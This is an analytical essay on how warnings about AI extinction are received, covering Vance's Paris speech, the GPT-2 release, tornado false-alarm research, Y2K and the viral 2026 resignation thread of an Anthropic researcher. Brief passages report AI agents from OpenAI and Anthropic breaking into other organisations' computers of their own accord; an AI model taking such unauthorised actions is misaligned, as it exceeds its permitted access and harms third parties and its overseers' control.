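Donald Trump returned to office on 20 January 2025 and revoked Biden's order the same day. The Chinese company DeepSeek also released R1 that day, a model that came close to the best American ones, reportedly at a much lower cost. Three weeks later, Vance argued in Paris that restricting AI now would unfairly benefit companies that were already ahead and could kill the industry "just as it's taking off", according to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). His best-known line, in The Spectator's *JD Vance’s full speech on AI and the EU*, was that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". Safety had become associated with the defeated Democrats. The Journal reported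 that Vance also criticised Biden's administration as far too risk averse and referred derisively to a speech Harris had given at the earlier summit.

Vance argued that other things, including rivalry with other states, mattered more than the risk of extinction. He did not argue that AI couldn't kill everyone. In Grabien's *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris*, he says that authoritarian regimes have stolen AI and used it to strengthen their armed forces. Competition with China makes a warning less useful to an American official, even one who believes it, because slowing down alone might only let China win. But that argument assumes that whoever builds the most powerful AI first will control it, which the people giving the warnings deny. If they are right, AI could kill everyone whichever country builds it first.

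In March, Michael Richards (2025) of the US Chamber of Commerce welcomed the move away from the earlier summits' focus on safety, and R Street's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised Vance's speech as a rejection of European-style regulation. Both organisations already favoured light regulation, so their praise doesn't show that he had changed anyone's mind.

AI researchers' median estimate of the danger doubled between AI Impacts' surveys of 2023 and 2024. What officials stood to lose by repeating the warnings, and how little they could gain by acting on them, therefore explain the retreat better than a loss of belief among experts does. Officials' private opinions are harder to judge, because an American civil servant who feared extinction had good reason to stop mentioning it in 2025, and her silence would have looked the same as a change of mind.

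### What did OpenAI say about GPT-2?

People who distrust the warnings often cite an earlier alarm. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, and declined to release the full version. The next day the Independent ran the story under the headline *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators* (Cockburn, 2019). Seven years later, The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* still attributed "too dangerous to release" to OpenAI as a direct quotation.

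OpenAI's announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), doesn't contain that phrase or mention extinction. OpenAI worried that people would use the model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others, and produce abuse, spam and phishing messages. It called its decision to hold the model back an experiment and wrote, "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". It also said that other researchers could reproduce the work, so the decision would only allow more time for discussion. OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-2 made mistakes, such as sometimes writing about fires burning under water.

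OpenAI first published a version of GPT-2 less than a tenth of the size of the full model, then larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November 2019. In the meantime, it asked outsiders to study the risks. Researchers at Cornell University had people rate how credible the model's writing was, and the full version scored 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the next largest. This small difference made OpenAI more willing to release the full version. A team at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained versions on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist material, and showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI had found no strong evidence of actual misuse, but it acknowledged that it couldn't know about every threat.

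Reactions to the original decision had been mixed. IEEE Spectrum describes both overblown press coverage and complaints of self-promotion. The engineer Chip Huyen said at the time that the staged release wasn't particularly useful, because the work was so easy to replicate, but that it might set a useful precedent.

Little visible misuse of GPT-2 followed, perhaps because the model was too weak to do much harm, or because the delay in releasing it gave people time to prepare. The Decoder suggests that the harm never came partly because alternatives were already available. That seems backwards, since equally capable models from other people should have made misuse more likely. The lack of visible misuse therefore suggests that GPT-2 was fairly harmless. The general worry about misuse has held up better than the worry about that particular model. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are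 a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, dismisses the extinction warnings but lists fraud and deepfakes among the "real and present" dangers of AI. OpenAI was early in expecting misuse of this general kind in 2019.

In the spring of 2026 Anthropic gave only selected partners access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Commentators immediately recalled GPT-2. The Decoder points out that this time the company offered concrete evidence. Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. On one test it produced 181 working attacks on the Firefox browser, whereas its predecessor had produced two in several hundred attempts. Most of these results came from Anthropic, but Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading developer of Linux, had independently noticed that AI-written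 reports of security flaws had suddenly become good.

About two months later, Anthropic released the model to paying customers with added safeguards. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus described the pattern as "Scare, hype, release." He pointed out that Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark had all put their names to the GPT-2 announcement before they co-founded Anthropic. That is a fair reason to look for commercial motives. But Anthropic had said from the beginning that it meant to release models of this kind once it had better safeguards, so the release doesn't show that its original caution was fake. Marcus also remarked that the world had not ended, but Anthropic's warning had been about hacking.

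OpenAI's post is still online, and anyone can check it in a few minutes. Yet after repeated retelling, people now describe its modest worry about spam as a failed prophecy. An informational cascade among people who dismiss the warnings would look like this.

### Have the people who warn been wrong before?

Ball's article includes the claim that most predictions by people who work in AI have been wrong. Some were. In 2016 Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that AI would outperform them within five years, though he added that it might take ten. In 2025 American hospitals were still struggling to hire enough radiologists. In the late 1990s Yudkowsky, then about 20, thought 2020 was the most realistic date for an AI that improved itself beyond human level, and he expected a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015. He wanted to hasten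 such an AI then, so only his prediction of war was a warning.

Sceptics have made wrong predictions too. In January 2023, after ChatGPT got a D on one of his exams, the economist Bryan Caplan bet that no AI would reliably get As on them before 2029. Within about three months, GPT-4 got an A. Another sceptical prediction held, but narrowly. Yudkowsky's panellist had ruled out scores of 80 or 90 per cent on Winograd schemas until about the start of 2019. In February 2019 OpenAI reported that GPT-2 had set a record of 70.7 per cent, and other programs passed 90 before the end of that year.

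Caplan also has an open bet with Yudkowsky on whether AI will wipe out humanity by 1 January 2030. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 in 2017, because Yudkowsky could not collect after an extinction, and Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if it has not happened by then. The bet has a date by which it can be judged, unlike Vance's promise in Paris that AI "will never replace human beings".

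These examples can't show which side has the better record, because each side collects the other's mistakes and nobody has a complete list. Like Pinker's failed predictions, they mostly concern how fast AI will improve, not whether it will kill everyone.

### Do people ignore tornado warnings after false alarms?

Weather researchers have studied false alarms with much better data. Each tornado warning from the US National Weather Service (NWS) covers a specific area and period, and it counts as a false alarm if no tornado touches down in that area during that period. About 75 per cent of US tornado warnings are false alarms, a share known as the false-alarm ratio.

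Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004, controlling for differences such as the tornado's strength and how much notice people had. They estimated 12 to 29 per cent more deaths and 14 to 32 per cent more injuries where the local false-alarm ratio was one standard deviation higher. The study uses real casualty counts, which is a great advantage, but it has no data on whether anyone ignored a warning.

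For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) interviewed 804 residents of counties that had recently had tornado warnings, within a month of each event. They then tested whether the residents' actions were related to their county's false-alarm ratio over three years. A ratio ten percentage points higher was associated with 18 per cent lower odds of taking any protective action, which would reduce a 50 per cent chance of acting to about 45 per cent. For the same increase, the odds of taking shelter rather than doing nothing were 39 per cent lower. Trainor and colleagues believed this was the first direct quantitative evidence of such a link and urged significant caution in interpreting it.

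The researchers also found that residents had little idea how often the warnings in their area were false, which makes the link puzzling. Asked to rate the frequency of false alarms from 1 to 10, about 65 per cent answered 1 or 2, although in most areas more than half of the warnings were false. The actual ratio did not predict the rating once the researchers allowed for other factors. People may learn to relax without being able to say why, but counties with many false alarms may also differ in some other way that makes people less likely to shelter.

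Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed about 4,000 adults in the south-eastern United States, where most tornado deaths occur. They found no sign that a county's actual false-alarm ratio affected whether people had acted on a warning. People who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to have acted, with odds about 8 per cent higher for every ten percentage points in their estimate of the ratio. More than half of respondents said a false alarm would make them more likely to listen next time, although 44 per cent said it would make them more critical.

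| | Simmons and Sutter | Trainor and colleagues | Lim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Casualties of US tornadoes, 1986–2004 | 804 interviews soon after warnings | Four online surveys in 2016 |
| Area | United States | United States | Twelve south-eastern states |
| Where actual false alarms were more common | More deaths and injuries | Less protective action | No detectable difference in action |

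Lim and colleagues had a larger sample than Trainor and colleagues, so a small sample can't explain the disagreement. The margins of error implied by their figures are consistent with a fall of at most about 6 per cent in the odds of acting for each ten-point rise in the false-alarm ratio, a third of what Trainor and colleagues found. The difference in region might explain the disagreement, because the ratio averaged about 87 per cent in the counties that Lim and colleagues studied, and a rise from 80 to 90 per cent may matter less than a rise from 40 to 50. Lim and colleagues also relied on what people remembered, sometimes long after the storm.

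Their finding about perceived false alarms may arise because people who follow the weather closely notice more false alarms and also respond to more warnings. False alarms themselves probably don't encourage people to take shelter. Together, the studies suggest that false alarms may do some harm, but don't support the common belief that a few are enough to make everyone stop listening.

### A warning that never expires

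A tornado warning usually lasts less than an hour. The National Weather Service doesn't announce afterwards that a warning was false, but people can see for themselves whether a tornado came. A warning about AI extinction can't be declared false while companies continue to build more powerful systems, so nobody can calculate a false-alarm ratio for such warnings. Listeners can only count smaller claims that have had time to fail, such as the supposed alarm about GPT-2.

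Tornado and extinction warnings may also differ in their emotional effects. Lim and colleagues asked people how they felt when a warned tornado didn't arrive, and most reported much less fear and much more relief and gratitude than during the warning. Someone who takes an extinction warning seriously never gets that relief. Constant worry is tiring, so she may eventually stop paying attention even if no prediction has failed, and the tornado studies can't measure that effect.

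Heeding an AI warning may also require a much larger sacrifice than heeding a tornado warning. If three in four tornado warnings are false, a family that always shelters will spend a few hours in the basement for every real tornado. A country that halts AI development may give up large economic benefits for years, so it is reasonable to want stronger evidence first.

Americans underestimate the number of tornado false alarms, perhaps because nobody gains much by reminding them of last year's. Critics of AI companies and opponents of regulation do have reasons to keep reminding people of old warnings about AI, so the public may overestimate how often people have raised false alarms about it.

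People also care whether an alarm was reasonable at the time. When Trainor and colleagues asked residents to define a false alarm, 41 per cent described a justified warning about something that then didn't happen, and 35 per cent described a warning given without good cause. If people judge a warning by whether it was reasonable, a lab that explains its evidence and admits its doubts should lose less credibility than one that merely sounds frightened. OpenAI did both in 2019, but this helped it very little once newspapers had shortened the message.

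Forecasters can reduce false alarms by demanding stronger evidence before they issue a warning, but they will then miss more storms. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reported in 2017 that forecasters had recently made this change. Forecasters can see from each season's results whether they have gone too far. People who warn about extinction face the same choice, but they have no such results to learn from and would have no chance to adjust after a miss.

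### Why a heeded warning can look mistaken

The preparedness paradox is that a successful response to a danger removes the evidence that the danger was real. People see that nothing happened and conclude that the precautions were a waste of money.

The usual example is the Year 2000 bug. Many older programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they would have treated 2000 as 1900 and might have miscalculated pensions, rejected valid bank cards or stopped working. Businesses and governments spent years finding and fixing such programs, and the US Commerce Department estimated the cost at about $100 billion for the United States alone. On 1 January 2000 very little went wrong. The Pentagon temporarily lost data from some spy satellites, and it later emerged that a British hospital laboratory had miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women. Many people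 decided that the warnings had been a hoax.

A quiet new year in a well-prepared country is consistent with both a trivial Y2K bug and a serious one that was successfully repaired. Countries that prepared less are more informative. Italy and Russia had done far less than the United States and also had few serious problems, which suggests that some of the American spending was unnecessary. It doesn't show that all of it was, because other countries used software that American companies had already repaired, and some depended less on computers. The faults that the repairs missed show that the bug could do damage.

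People who warn about AI sometimes say that precautions prevented disaster, but the history of 2023 gives this explanation little support. The labs did not pause after the letter of March 2023. They trained much more powerful models, and no catastrophe followed. Safeguards may have prevented some smaller harms. People who signed the letter can more plausibly say that they were worried about later systems.

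The paradox is easy to abuse, because anyone can claim to have prevented a disaster that was never going to happen. Such a claim is convincing only when supported by a comparison with somebody who ignored the warning, or by measurements of the danger as it shrank. Scientists could measure the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, so when governments banned them and the damage slowed, few people concluded that the warning had been false. No similar measurement exists for the risk that AI will kill everyone.

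### Do earlier predictions of doom count against this one?

Sceptics can also point to alarms older than GPT-2. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, published in April 2026, lists nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation, global warming and finally AI among the things that were supposed to destroy civilization. Civilization has survived, so people seem to be drawn to the idea of technological apocalypse far more often than one happens. Palladium concedes that each prediction has its own reasoning, which readers should judge separately, but suspects that such ideas spread in similar ways because of a common cause.

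Some predictions on this list clearly failed. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote in *The Population Bomb* that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Famines did occur, but none on that scale. Others don't belong on a list of failures. The prediction that a nuclear war would destroy civilization hasn't been tested, because there hasn't been one, and global warming is still under way.

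Even a genuine string of failed predictions would lower the probability of the next disaster less than people might expect. It can justify doubting the next warning, but not complete confidence that the warning is false. Suppose five predictions of doom have failed and we know nothing else about the sixth. A rule devised by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace puts its chance of coming true at one in seven, about 14 per cent. After twenty failures, the chance is one in 22, about 4.5 per cent. The rule assumes all the predictions are equally plausible, which is doubtful, so these figures are not estimates for AI.

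Nobody can look back on a prediction of extinction that came true. If 1,000 planets each develop five technologies, and each technology has a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone on its planet, about 31 planets will survive all five. If the chance is only 1 per cent each time, about 951 will survive. If people on every planet predict extinction each time, historians on any surviving planet will find five failed predictions, whether the chance was 50 per cent or 1 per cent.

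Survival is still some evidence of safety. The safer planets have about thirty times as many survivors, so a historian who might be living on either kind should think hers is probably safer. Some philosophers reject this inference because she could never have found herself on a dead planet. On either view, she can't treat her list as an ordinary sample of predictions, in which true ones were as likely to appear as false ones.

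Predictions of smaller disasters don't have this problem, because people survive to check them. Palladium traces the first popular technological apocalypse to the years after the First World War, when writers feared that new weapons would end civilization. Civilization survived, but some of those writers had also predicted that bombers would attack cities indiscriminately, and Palladium credits them for it. Counting their warnings as a simple failure leaves out the part that came true. A fair record would also include reassurances, and Palladium notes that before 1914 many people believed humanity was progressing beyond wars of that kind.

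Palladium's history also undermines the idea that people will believe any story of technological doom. In the nineteenth century, intellectuals worried that industrial civilization would end when the coal ran out, but the public took almost no notice. Fear of new weapons spread only after millions of people had seen what machine guns could do. The availability heuristic would explain the difference. Like the warnings about coal, those of 2023 came from respected people and described a disaster that nobody had seen.

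## Why did one resignation in September 2026 reach the whole public when earlier ones had not?

On the evening of Tuesday 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, an almost unknown 27-year-old British mathematician, posted a warning of extinction by AI in seven messages on X from a park bench in San Francisco. The first message had more than 110 million views within about a day, although there was still no AI disaster to point to. Much better-known people had given similar warnings and attracted far less attention.

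### The first night

Coxon joined OpenAI in 2023 and moved to Anthropic in 2026 because of its reputation for safety, according to Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* (2026). At both companies he worked on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from huge amounts of text. In his thread, Coxon accused both of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He wrote that many people at OpenAI hadn't grasped the stakes, and that people at Anthropic had, but felt they had to reach superintelligence first because they trusted nobody else to act responsibly. He hoped American labs would agree to slow down, thought a temporary ban on improving AI might be necessary, and urged researchers to "call for different conditions".

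amuse on X, a newsletter that opposes the regulation many of Coxon's supporters want, gives the times of the first evening.

| US Eastern time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:46 pm | The *Wall Street Journal* publishes an exclusive story about Coxon's resignation |
| 8:04 pm | Coxon posts his thread |
| By about 8:19 pm | Three advocates of AI safety have shared it with comments |
| 9:27 pm | Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, endorses it |
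| Next morning | Senator Bernie Sanders cites Coxon, and Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois follows 42 minutes later |

Hubinger, whose team studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, wrote "Jacob is correct here" and put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10 per cent. He added that Anthropic didn't yet have a plan for controlling superintelligence. He later clarified that he thought the risk from present models was low (Financial Express, *'I resigned from Anthropic'*, 2026). Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI, put the risk at 70 per cent unless governments regulated AI or the labs slowed down together.

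The post had 86 million views by Wednesday morning, according to Harding's *Anthropic Researcher Claims AI Could ‘Kill Us All,’ Publicly Quits*. It had 123 million after 24 hours, and Forlini (2026) reported over 150 million by Thursday afternoon. On Sunday, *I Agree With Jacob*, by the blogger paddo (2026), put the count at 169 million. Almost three-quarters of those views came in the first day. X can count the same person more than once, so the number of views is not the number of people who saw the post.

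Coxon gave interviews to CNN, CBS and Fox News. The newsletter Understanding AI noted that the subject was appearing well outside the technology press. The singer Sheryl Crow mentioned his resignation on Instagram, and the celebrity news site TMZ asked the actor Matt Damon about human extinction. Republican Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and in Britain a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence.

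On Saturday 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed coordination between companies and between countries, as well as outside evaluators working inside the labs, and committed Anthropic to letting them in. The next day he told CNN, "I agree with Jacob [Coxon] much more than I disagree with him." According to the news agency ANI, Sam Altman agreed that AI development needed to be paced and promised to match the commitment on evaluators, and Elon Musk posted "Dario is right". Amodei agreed with Coxon about the danger but proposed a different remedy. As paddo points out, Coxon had suggested a temporary ban on improving models, whereas Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

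### How different were the earlier departures?

Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligent AI, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Later that year, William Saunders told a US Senate committee that he had left OpenAI because he had lost faith that it would make responsible decisions on its own. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 with a letter warning that "the world is in peril". The table compares three of these departures with an essay that the entrepreneur Matt Shumer posted in February 2026. The figures for Leike and Sharma come from Lichtenberg (2026), *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, and the figure for Shumer comes from Kahn (2026), *Matt Shumer’s viral blog about AI’s looming impact on knowledge workers*.

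| Post on X | Date | Views |
|---|---|---|
| Leike leaves OpenAI | May 2024 | 6.1 million |
| Sharma leaves Anthropic | February 2026 | About 1 million in 48 hours |
| Shumer warns that AI will take over office work | February 2026 | 55 million in 24 hours |
| Coxon leaves Anthropic | September 2026 | 123 million in 24 hours |

Coxon wrote that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade", which anyone can understand and repeat. The line Lichtenberg quotes from Leike's post is about a company's priorities, though Lichtenberg calls the two posts nearly identical. Sharma's letter was about AI and other dangers, and he was leaving to write and study poetry. This contrast fits Nate Soares's view that warnings work best when people state them without embarrassment. But plain wording can't be the whole explanation, since Soares and Yudkowsky had already put an even blunter claim on the cover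 of a book.

Readers also seem to have found Sharma's post worth sharing. About 5,000 people reposted it, or one for every 200 views. Coxon's post had 164,000 reposts by 13 September, or about one for every 1,000 views. The comparison suggests that Sharma's post reached fewer people for some reason other than a lack of interest among its readers. It doesn't show that his message was better, because his first readers were probably more interested in AI safety than the millions of strangers who saw Coxon's post.

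### Had the summer made people readier to speak?

During the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic admitted that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers. Insiders at several labs had become more outspoken before Coxon was, as we would expect if these incidents had made people more willing to speak out. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the July letter *Pacing the Frontier* had gathered more than 1,300 signatures from lab employees by September. Two days before Coxon posted, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that racing towards AI that improves itself was risky, and he favoured binding rules to slow it down. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (Axios, 2026) reports that Altman gave a similar warning within days of Coxon's thread.

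Coxon was therefore much safer than the first speaker in Granovetter's crowd, who acts when nobody else has. He also had an example, telling CNN that OpenAI's agents had "hacked into third-party infrastructure entirely of their own accord". Leike had no such story in 2024. Coxon attributes the response largely to timing, according to Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun*.

After Leike's departure, Americans also turned against the data centres that AI companies were building, mainly because of electricity bills. Lichtenberg thinks this made them more willing to believe the worst about AI. He notes that opposition became a majority view in February and March 2026, as Sharma was leaving. By the time Coxon posted, the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, who had welcomed the industry, were trying to pause or restrict construction.

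With so few departures to compare, we can't separate the effect of the break-ins from that of the data centres. Even together, they were not enough to make a warning spread this far. The July letter appeared after public opinion had turned and after the best-known break-in, and it had far more insiders behind it than Coxon's thread, but it had far less effect. People may find it easier to remember one young man who quit his job than a list of 1,100 names. The letter also asked the government to support tools for slowing AI down, which is harder to put in a headline than "kill us all".

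### Did his colleagues' agreement make the difference?

paddo thinks that the replies, rather than the message, made the post famous. When earlier researchers resigned, the people still at the company mostly kept quiet. This time a senior employee agreed within an hour and a half and gave a number. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* likewise calls the warning "vastly more explosive" after Hubinger's reply.

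If that is right, the post should have spread much faster after 9:27 pm. The figure of 86 million views is from the following morning, so it can't show whether this happened. Hubinger may also have replied because the post was already spreading quickly. X presumably has the data to settle this, since it counts views.

Hubinger's support for Coxon differed from anything Leike had received. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, left in the same month as Leike, but the company could say that both men had moved on. Anthropic could not easily dismiss Coxon when Hubinger, the head of one of its own research teams, said he was correct. Joe Benton also called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Fortune described Benton as an Anthropic researcher, but Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* reports that he had left in late August. Benton and Coxon had once been on the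 same British team at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

Coxon said that people who build AI believe it could kill everyone, and Hubinger and Marks could confirm this directly by saying that they do. Their replies are much weaker evidence for his other claim, that AI really could kill everyone, because all three had worked at the same company and heard the same arguments.

### Did people trust him because he gave up his shares?

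On the Wednesday after he resigned, Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left Anthropic two months before any of his shares would have vested, or become his to keep. He said he therefore had nothing to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Because he gave up those shares by leaving, his resignation was more convincing than a departure after years of collecting shares.

He did keep shares in OpenAI, which he had accused of gambling with people's lives. His warning could raise their value if it made AI seem powerful, or lower it if it led to a pause. Reports disagree about how long he had been at Anthropic. He told Axios four months, but paddo cites the Daily Caller's report that he arrived in July, and some critics say he was there for only six weeks. If the critics are right, he had much longer to wait for his shares and gave up a less certain reward. RedState's *AI 'Whistleblower'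 Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (2026) reverses the argument, saying that a man with no vested shares had "no financial skin in the game".

The sacrifice of shares probably had little to do with the post's initial spread. The thread doesn't mention the shares, and the post already had more than 115 million views when Axios published the story. Daniel Kokotajlo had put his shares at risk in 2024 without attracting comparable attention. The shares more likely mattered afterwards, when people who had heard the warning were deciding whether to believe it.

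### How much did the organised launch matter?

David Sacks, who has advised the White House on AI, stressed on the *All-In* podcast how well prepared the launch looked. The title of Basu's *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (2026) suggests that he has a receptive audience in Washington. Sacks pointed out that the *Wall Street Journal* published its story 18 minutes before the thread, so somebody must have briefed it. The first three people to share the post with a comment were all professional advocates, including Kokotajlo. The fourteenth, after about 27 minutes, worked on AI safety at Coefficient Giving, one of the field's main funders.

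Coxon says he decided to leave on his own and then asked friends and people in AI safety for advice. According to Hindustan Times, those people quickly amplified his statements. He told the *Washington Post* that he had gathered about ten people in a group chat to help spread the post, but had not worked with any organisation to promote it beforehand. When Bret Baier of Fox News asked on 9 September whether he had worked with any third parties, he answered, "Not at all." Pirate Wires, a technology publication, then obtained an email sent the same day in which a public relations firm tried to book an interview for him. The firm also represents Yudkowsky and had arranged interviews for Soares to coincide with Coxon's.

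Coxon's answer to Baier was therefore misleading at best, unless he didn't know what the firm was doing. There is good evidence that he had help, and Kuran and Sunstein would call his helpers availability entrepreneurs. paddo's reply that anyone who leaves a company with a message to deliver will brief a newspaper first is a fair defence of the launch, but not of Coxon's denial.

A good launch alone does not explain why Coxon's thread spread so far. The people who helped launch it had years of practice, wealthy donors and a book by two well-known authors, but had never reached so many people so quickly. The help may still have been necessary. Musk said he couldn't recall a new account with almost no earlier posts getting such a reception, and without a newspaper story and some well-connected friends, the thread might have gone unread.

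### How much was luck?

A difference of 169 to 1 between Coxon's and Sharma's audiences looks as though it needs a large cause. A simple model shows why it may not. Suppose a post starts with 100,000 views, and each view leads on average to *m* more, because some people share what they see. As long as *m* is below one, the total is

100,000 ÷ (1 − *m*).

If *m* is 0.9, the post ends with 1 million views, about as many as Sharma's. If *m* is 0.984, it ends with about 6 million, close to Leike's, and if *m* is 0.9994, with about 167 million. Each view therefore has to produce only 11 per cent more new views for the post to reach 167 million instead of 1 million. A topical story, a blunter sentence and a reply from Hubinger could together easily make that much difference, and so could luck.

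In this model, advocates who only enlarge a post's first audience increase its total views only in proportion. If they made that audience ten times larger, Sharma's 1 million views would become 10 million, still far short of Coxon's total. But if X's software shows a post to more people when it does well in its first few minutes, early sharing also raises *m*, and a group chat of ten people could matter a good deal. The model also ignores that a post eventually runs out of new people to reach.

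Similar posts had very different results, and even the people involved were surprised, which is what we would expect if luck matters a lot. Coxon told the *Wall Street Journal* that he had not expected such a response. In February, Shumer's essay got about 55 times as many views as Sharma's letter, in half the time. So an alarming text about AI could spread on the platform that month, though most readers care more about losing their jobs than about why a researcher resigned. Lichtenberg suggests that a cascade can start simply because of when the software picks up a post or who shares it first.

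Luck probably explains why the breakthrough came from Coxon on 8 September rather than from Benton a few weeks earlier. But luck can explain any outcome, and nobody can rerun that evening to see how often the same thread would have failed. The summer's events better explain why so many people were ready to listen.

### Did Coxon disclose anything?

Many people called Coxon a whistleblower, but he rejects the word because he revealed no company secrets. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of its competitors. When WIRED asked whether the company was cutting corners, he said, "No, not yet." He worried about what the race would make companies do later. Sacks and the X account amuse object that the press treated this forecast as if it were a leaked document. Axios itself told readers that such vague warnings are "impossible to validate or appraise".

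This objection is strong against anyone who took the thread as new evidence about AI. The thread contains no experiment or internal document, and its one concrete incident, the attack on the AI company Hugging Face, was already public. It did provide testimony about what people in the labs think, but that testimony was less consistent than it seemed. Coxon wrote that "the people building AI" earnestly believe it could kill everyone by 2030, then wrote in his next post that many people at OpenAI had not deeply taken in what was at stake. OpenAI is one of the largest companies building AI, so the first claim is too sweeping.

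The warning also became more alarming as people repeated it. Coxon's deadline was the end of the decade, a little over four years away, and he gave no probability. Hubinger put the probability of extinction at more than 10 per cent, but over the next ten years. paddo combined the two and reported that Hubinger put extinction at over 10 per cent "this decade", which is the same risk in less than half the time.

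Gary Marcus titled his reply *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans by 2030*, addressing Coxon's CNN interviewer. Coxon had written only that AI "could" do so, and in the interview he said, "Right now there's no risk of extinction." According to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, he explained that current models aren't intelligent enough to outsmart people to that degree. In his title, Marcus therefore rejects a stronger claim than Coxon made. The correction may still have been useful, since viewers who hear about extinction and a date in the same sentence can easily mistake a possibility for a prediction.

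Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, said he admired Coxon's courage but questioned his claims about the future and called predictions of armageddon irresponsible. A slowdown would reduce Nvidia's chip sales. Forlini complained that Coxon had left people anxious without saying what they should do. Coxon's thread does suggest actions for researchers and companies, but none for the general public.

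Other critics attacked Coxon himself. Gizmodo called him an "AI Doomlord". Sacks suggested that he might have joined Anthropic already planning to leave, and mentioned that he had received a scholarship of about $20,000 from a programme funded by Good Ventures, a foundation that also pays for much AI safety research. Even the X account amuse, which agrees with Sacks on most points, admits that the scholarship doesn't show whether he had planned to leave. Accounts from friends and colleagues make it seem unlikely that he was a plant. One friend had tried and failed to persuade him to leave pretraining for safety work, and a former colleague at OpenAI remembered him as a "normal researcher". He had planned to appear on Sacks's podcast, but cancelled that morning.

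None of these attacks affects what Hubinger and Marks confirmed. Even if Coxon had been a plant, the people who run Anthropic's safety teams would still have said they fear extinction.

### Which parts were a cascade?

Hubinger and Marks already had their opinions and learned nothing about AI from the thread. They gave those opinions once a colleague had spoken and millions of people were listening. This looks like a reputational cascade breaking down. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called it a preference cascade, and paddo agrees.

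I would expect a large cascade of this kind to have brought out many people who had been silent. Only a handful of lab employees are on record as joining in that week, and some of their views were not secret. Axios points out that Geoffrey Hinton had put the chance of extinction at 10 to 20 per cent, and that Amodei had told Axios in 2025 of a 25 per cent chance of things going "really, really badly". The thread seems to have brought these opinions to a wider public more than it revealed them.

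Social pressure at Anthropic may even have kept skeptics quiet. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya suggested that its managers could not disown Hubinger because so many of their staff agreed with him. If senior employees are the most worried, as Marks says, a junior employee who thought the thread absurd had good reason not to say so that week.

Many people first learned from the thread that researchers at leading AI companies gave such odds, and it is reasonable to become more worried on learning this. People who became more worried because so many others were sharing the post were joining an informational cascade. The view count encouraged this, because almost every report mentioned it and a reader could mistake 170 million views for 170 million people who agreed. Lichtenberg warned his readers that the size of Coxon's audience didn't make his claim more credible than Sharma's or Hinton's.

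Researchers could measure this effect by showing the thread to people who hadn't seen it and asking how worried they were. Half would see the true view count and half a count of 900. If the first group were more worried, the difference would come from the view count and not from anything Coxon wrote.

The politicians fit neither kind of cascade well. Queally reports in *Anthropic Researcher Quits, Citing Internal Fears That AI ‘Could Kill Us All’* that Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had announced a bill to ban superintelligence the week before the thread. They could cite Coxon as a witness, but he didn't change their minds. Cruz's remark that extinction is frightening makes it less risky for other Republicans to agree, but it doesn't show whether he had thought so all along.

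Coxon's effect on the chief executives is harder still to judge. Amodei's essay looks like a response because it appeared four days after the thread, but paddo describes a coordinated launch that put four chief executives in one news cycle, which may have taken longer than four days to arrange. If Amodei had been planning the essay since August, Coxon may have affected only how people received it. Once Amodei had published, his rivals would have looked reckless if they openly refused to consider slowing down, so their agreement is weak evidence of what they privately wanted.

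Repetition also helped the people who dismissed the thread. A quotation of Huang calling the thread "outlandish" spread online, but paddo could not find an original source for the quotation. Sacks's doubts about the launch spread from his podcast to newsletters and news sites, where a reader could see the same few facts many times and mistake each repetition for more evidence.

### Did the attention last?

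Views of the post soon levelled off. It gained about 46 million between the end of its first day and 13 September, but on 25 September RedState still put the total at only "more than 170 million". Media interest in the subject lasted longer. Perrigo's *The AI Tipping Point* (2026) was TIME's cover story a week after the resignation, and in early October Cybernews was asking AI researchers about the danger.

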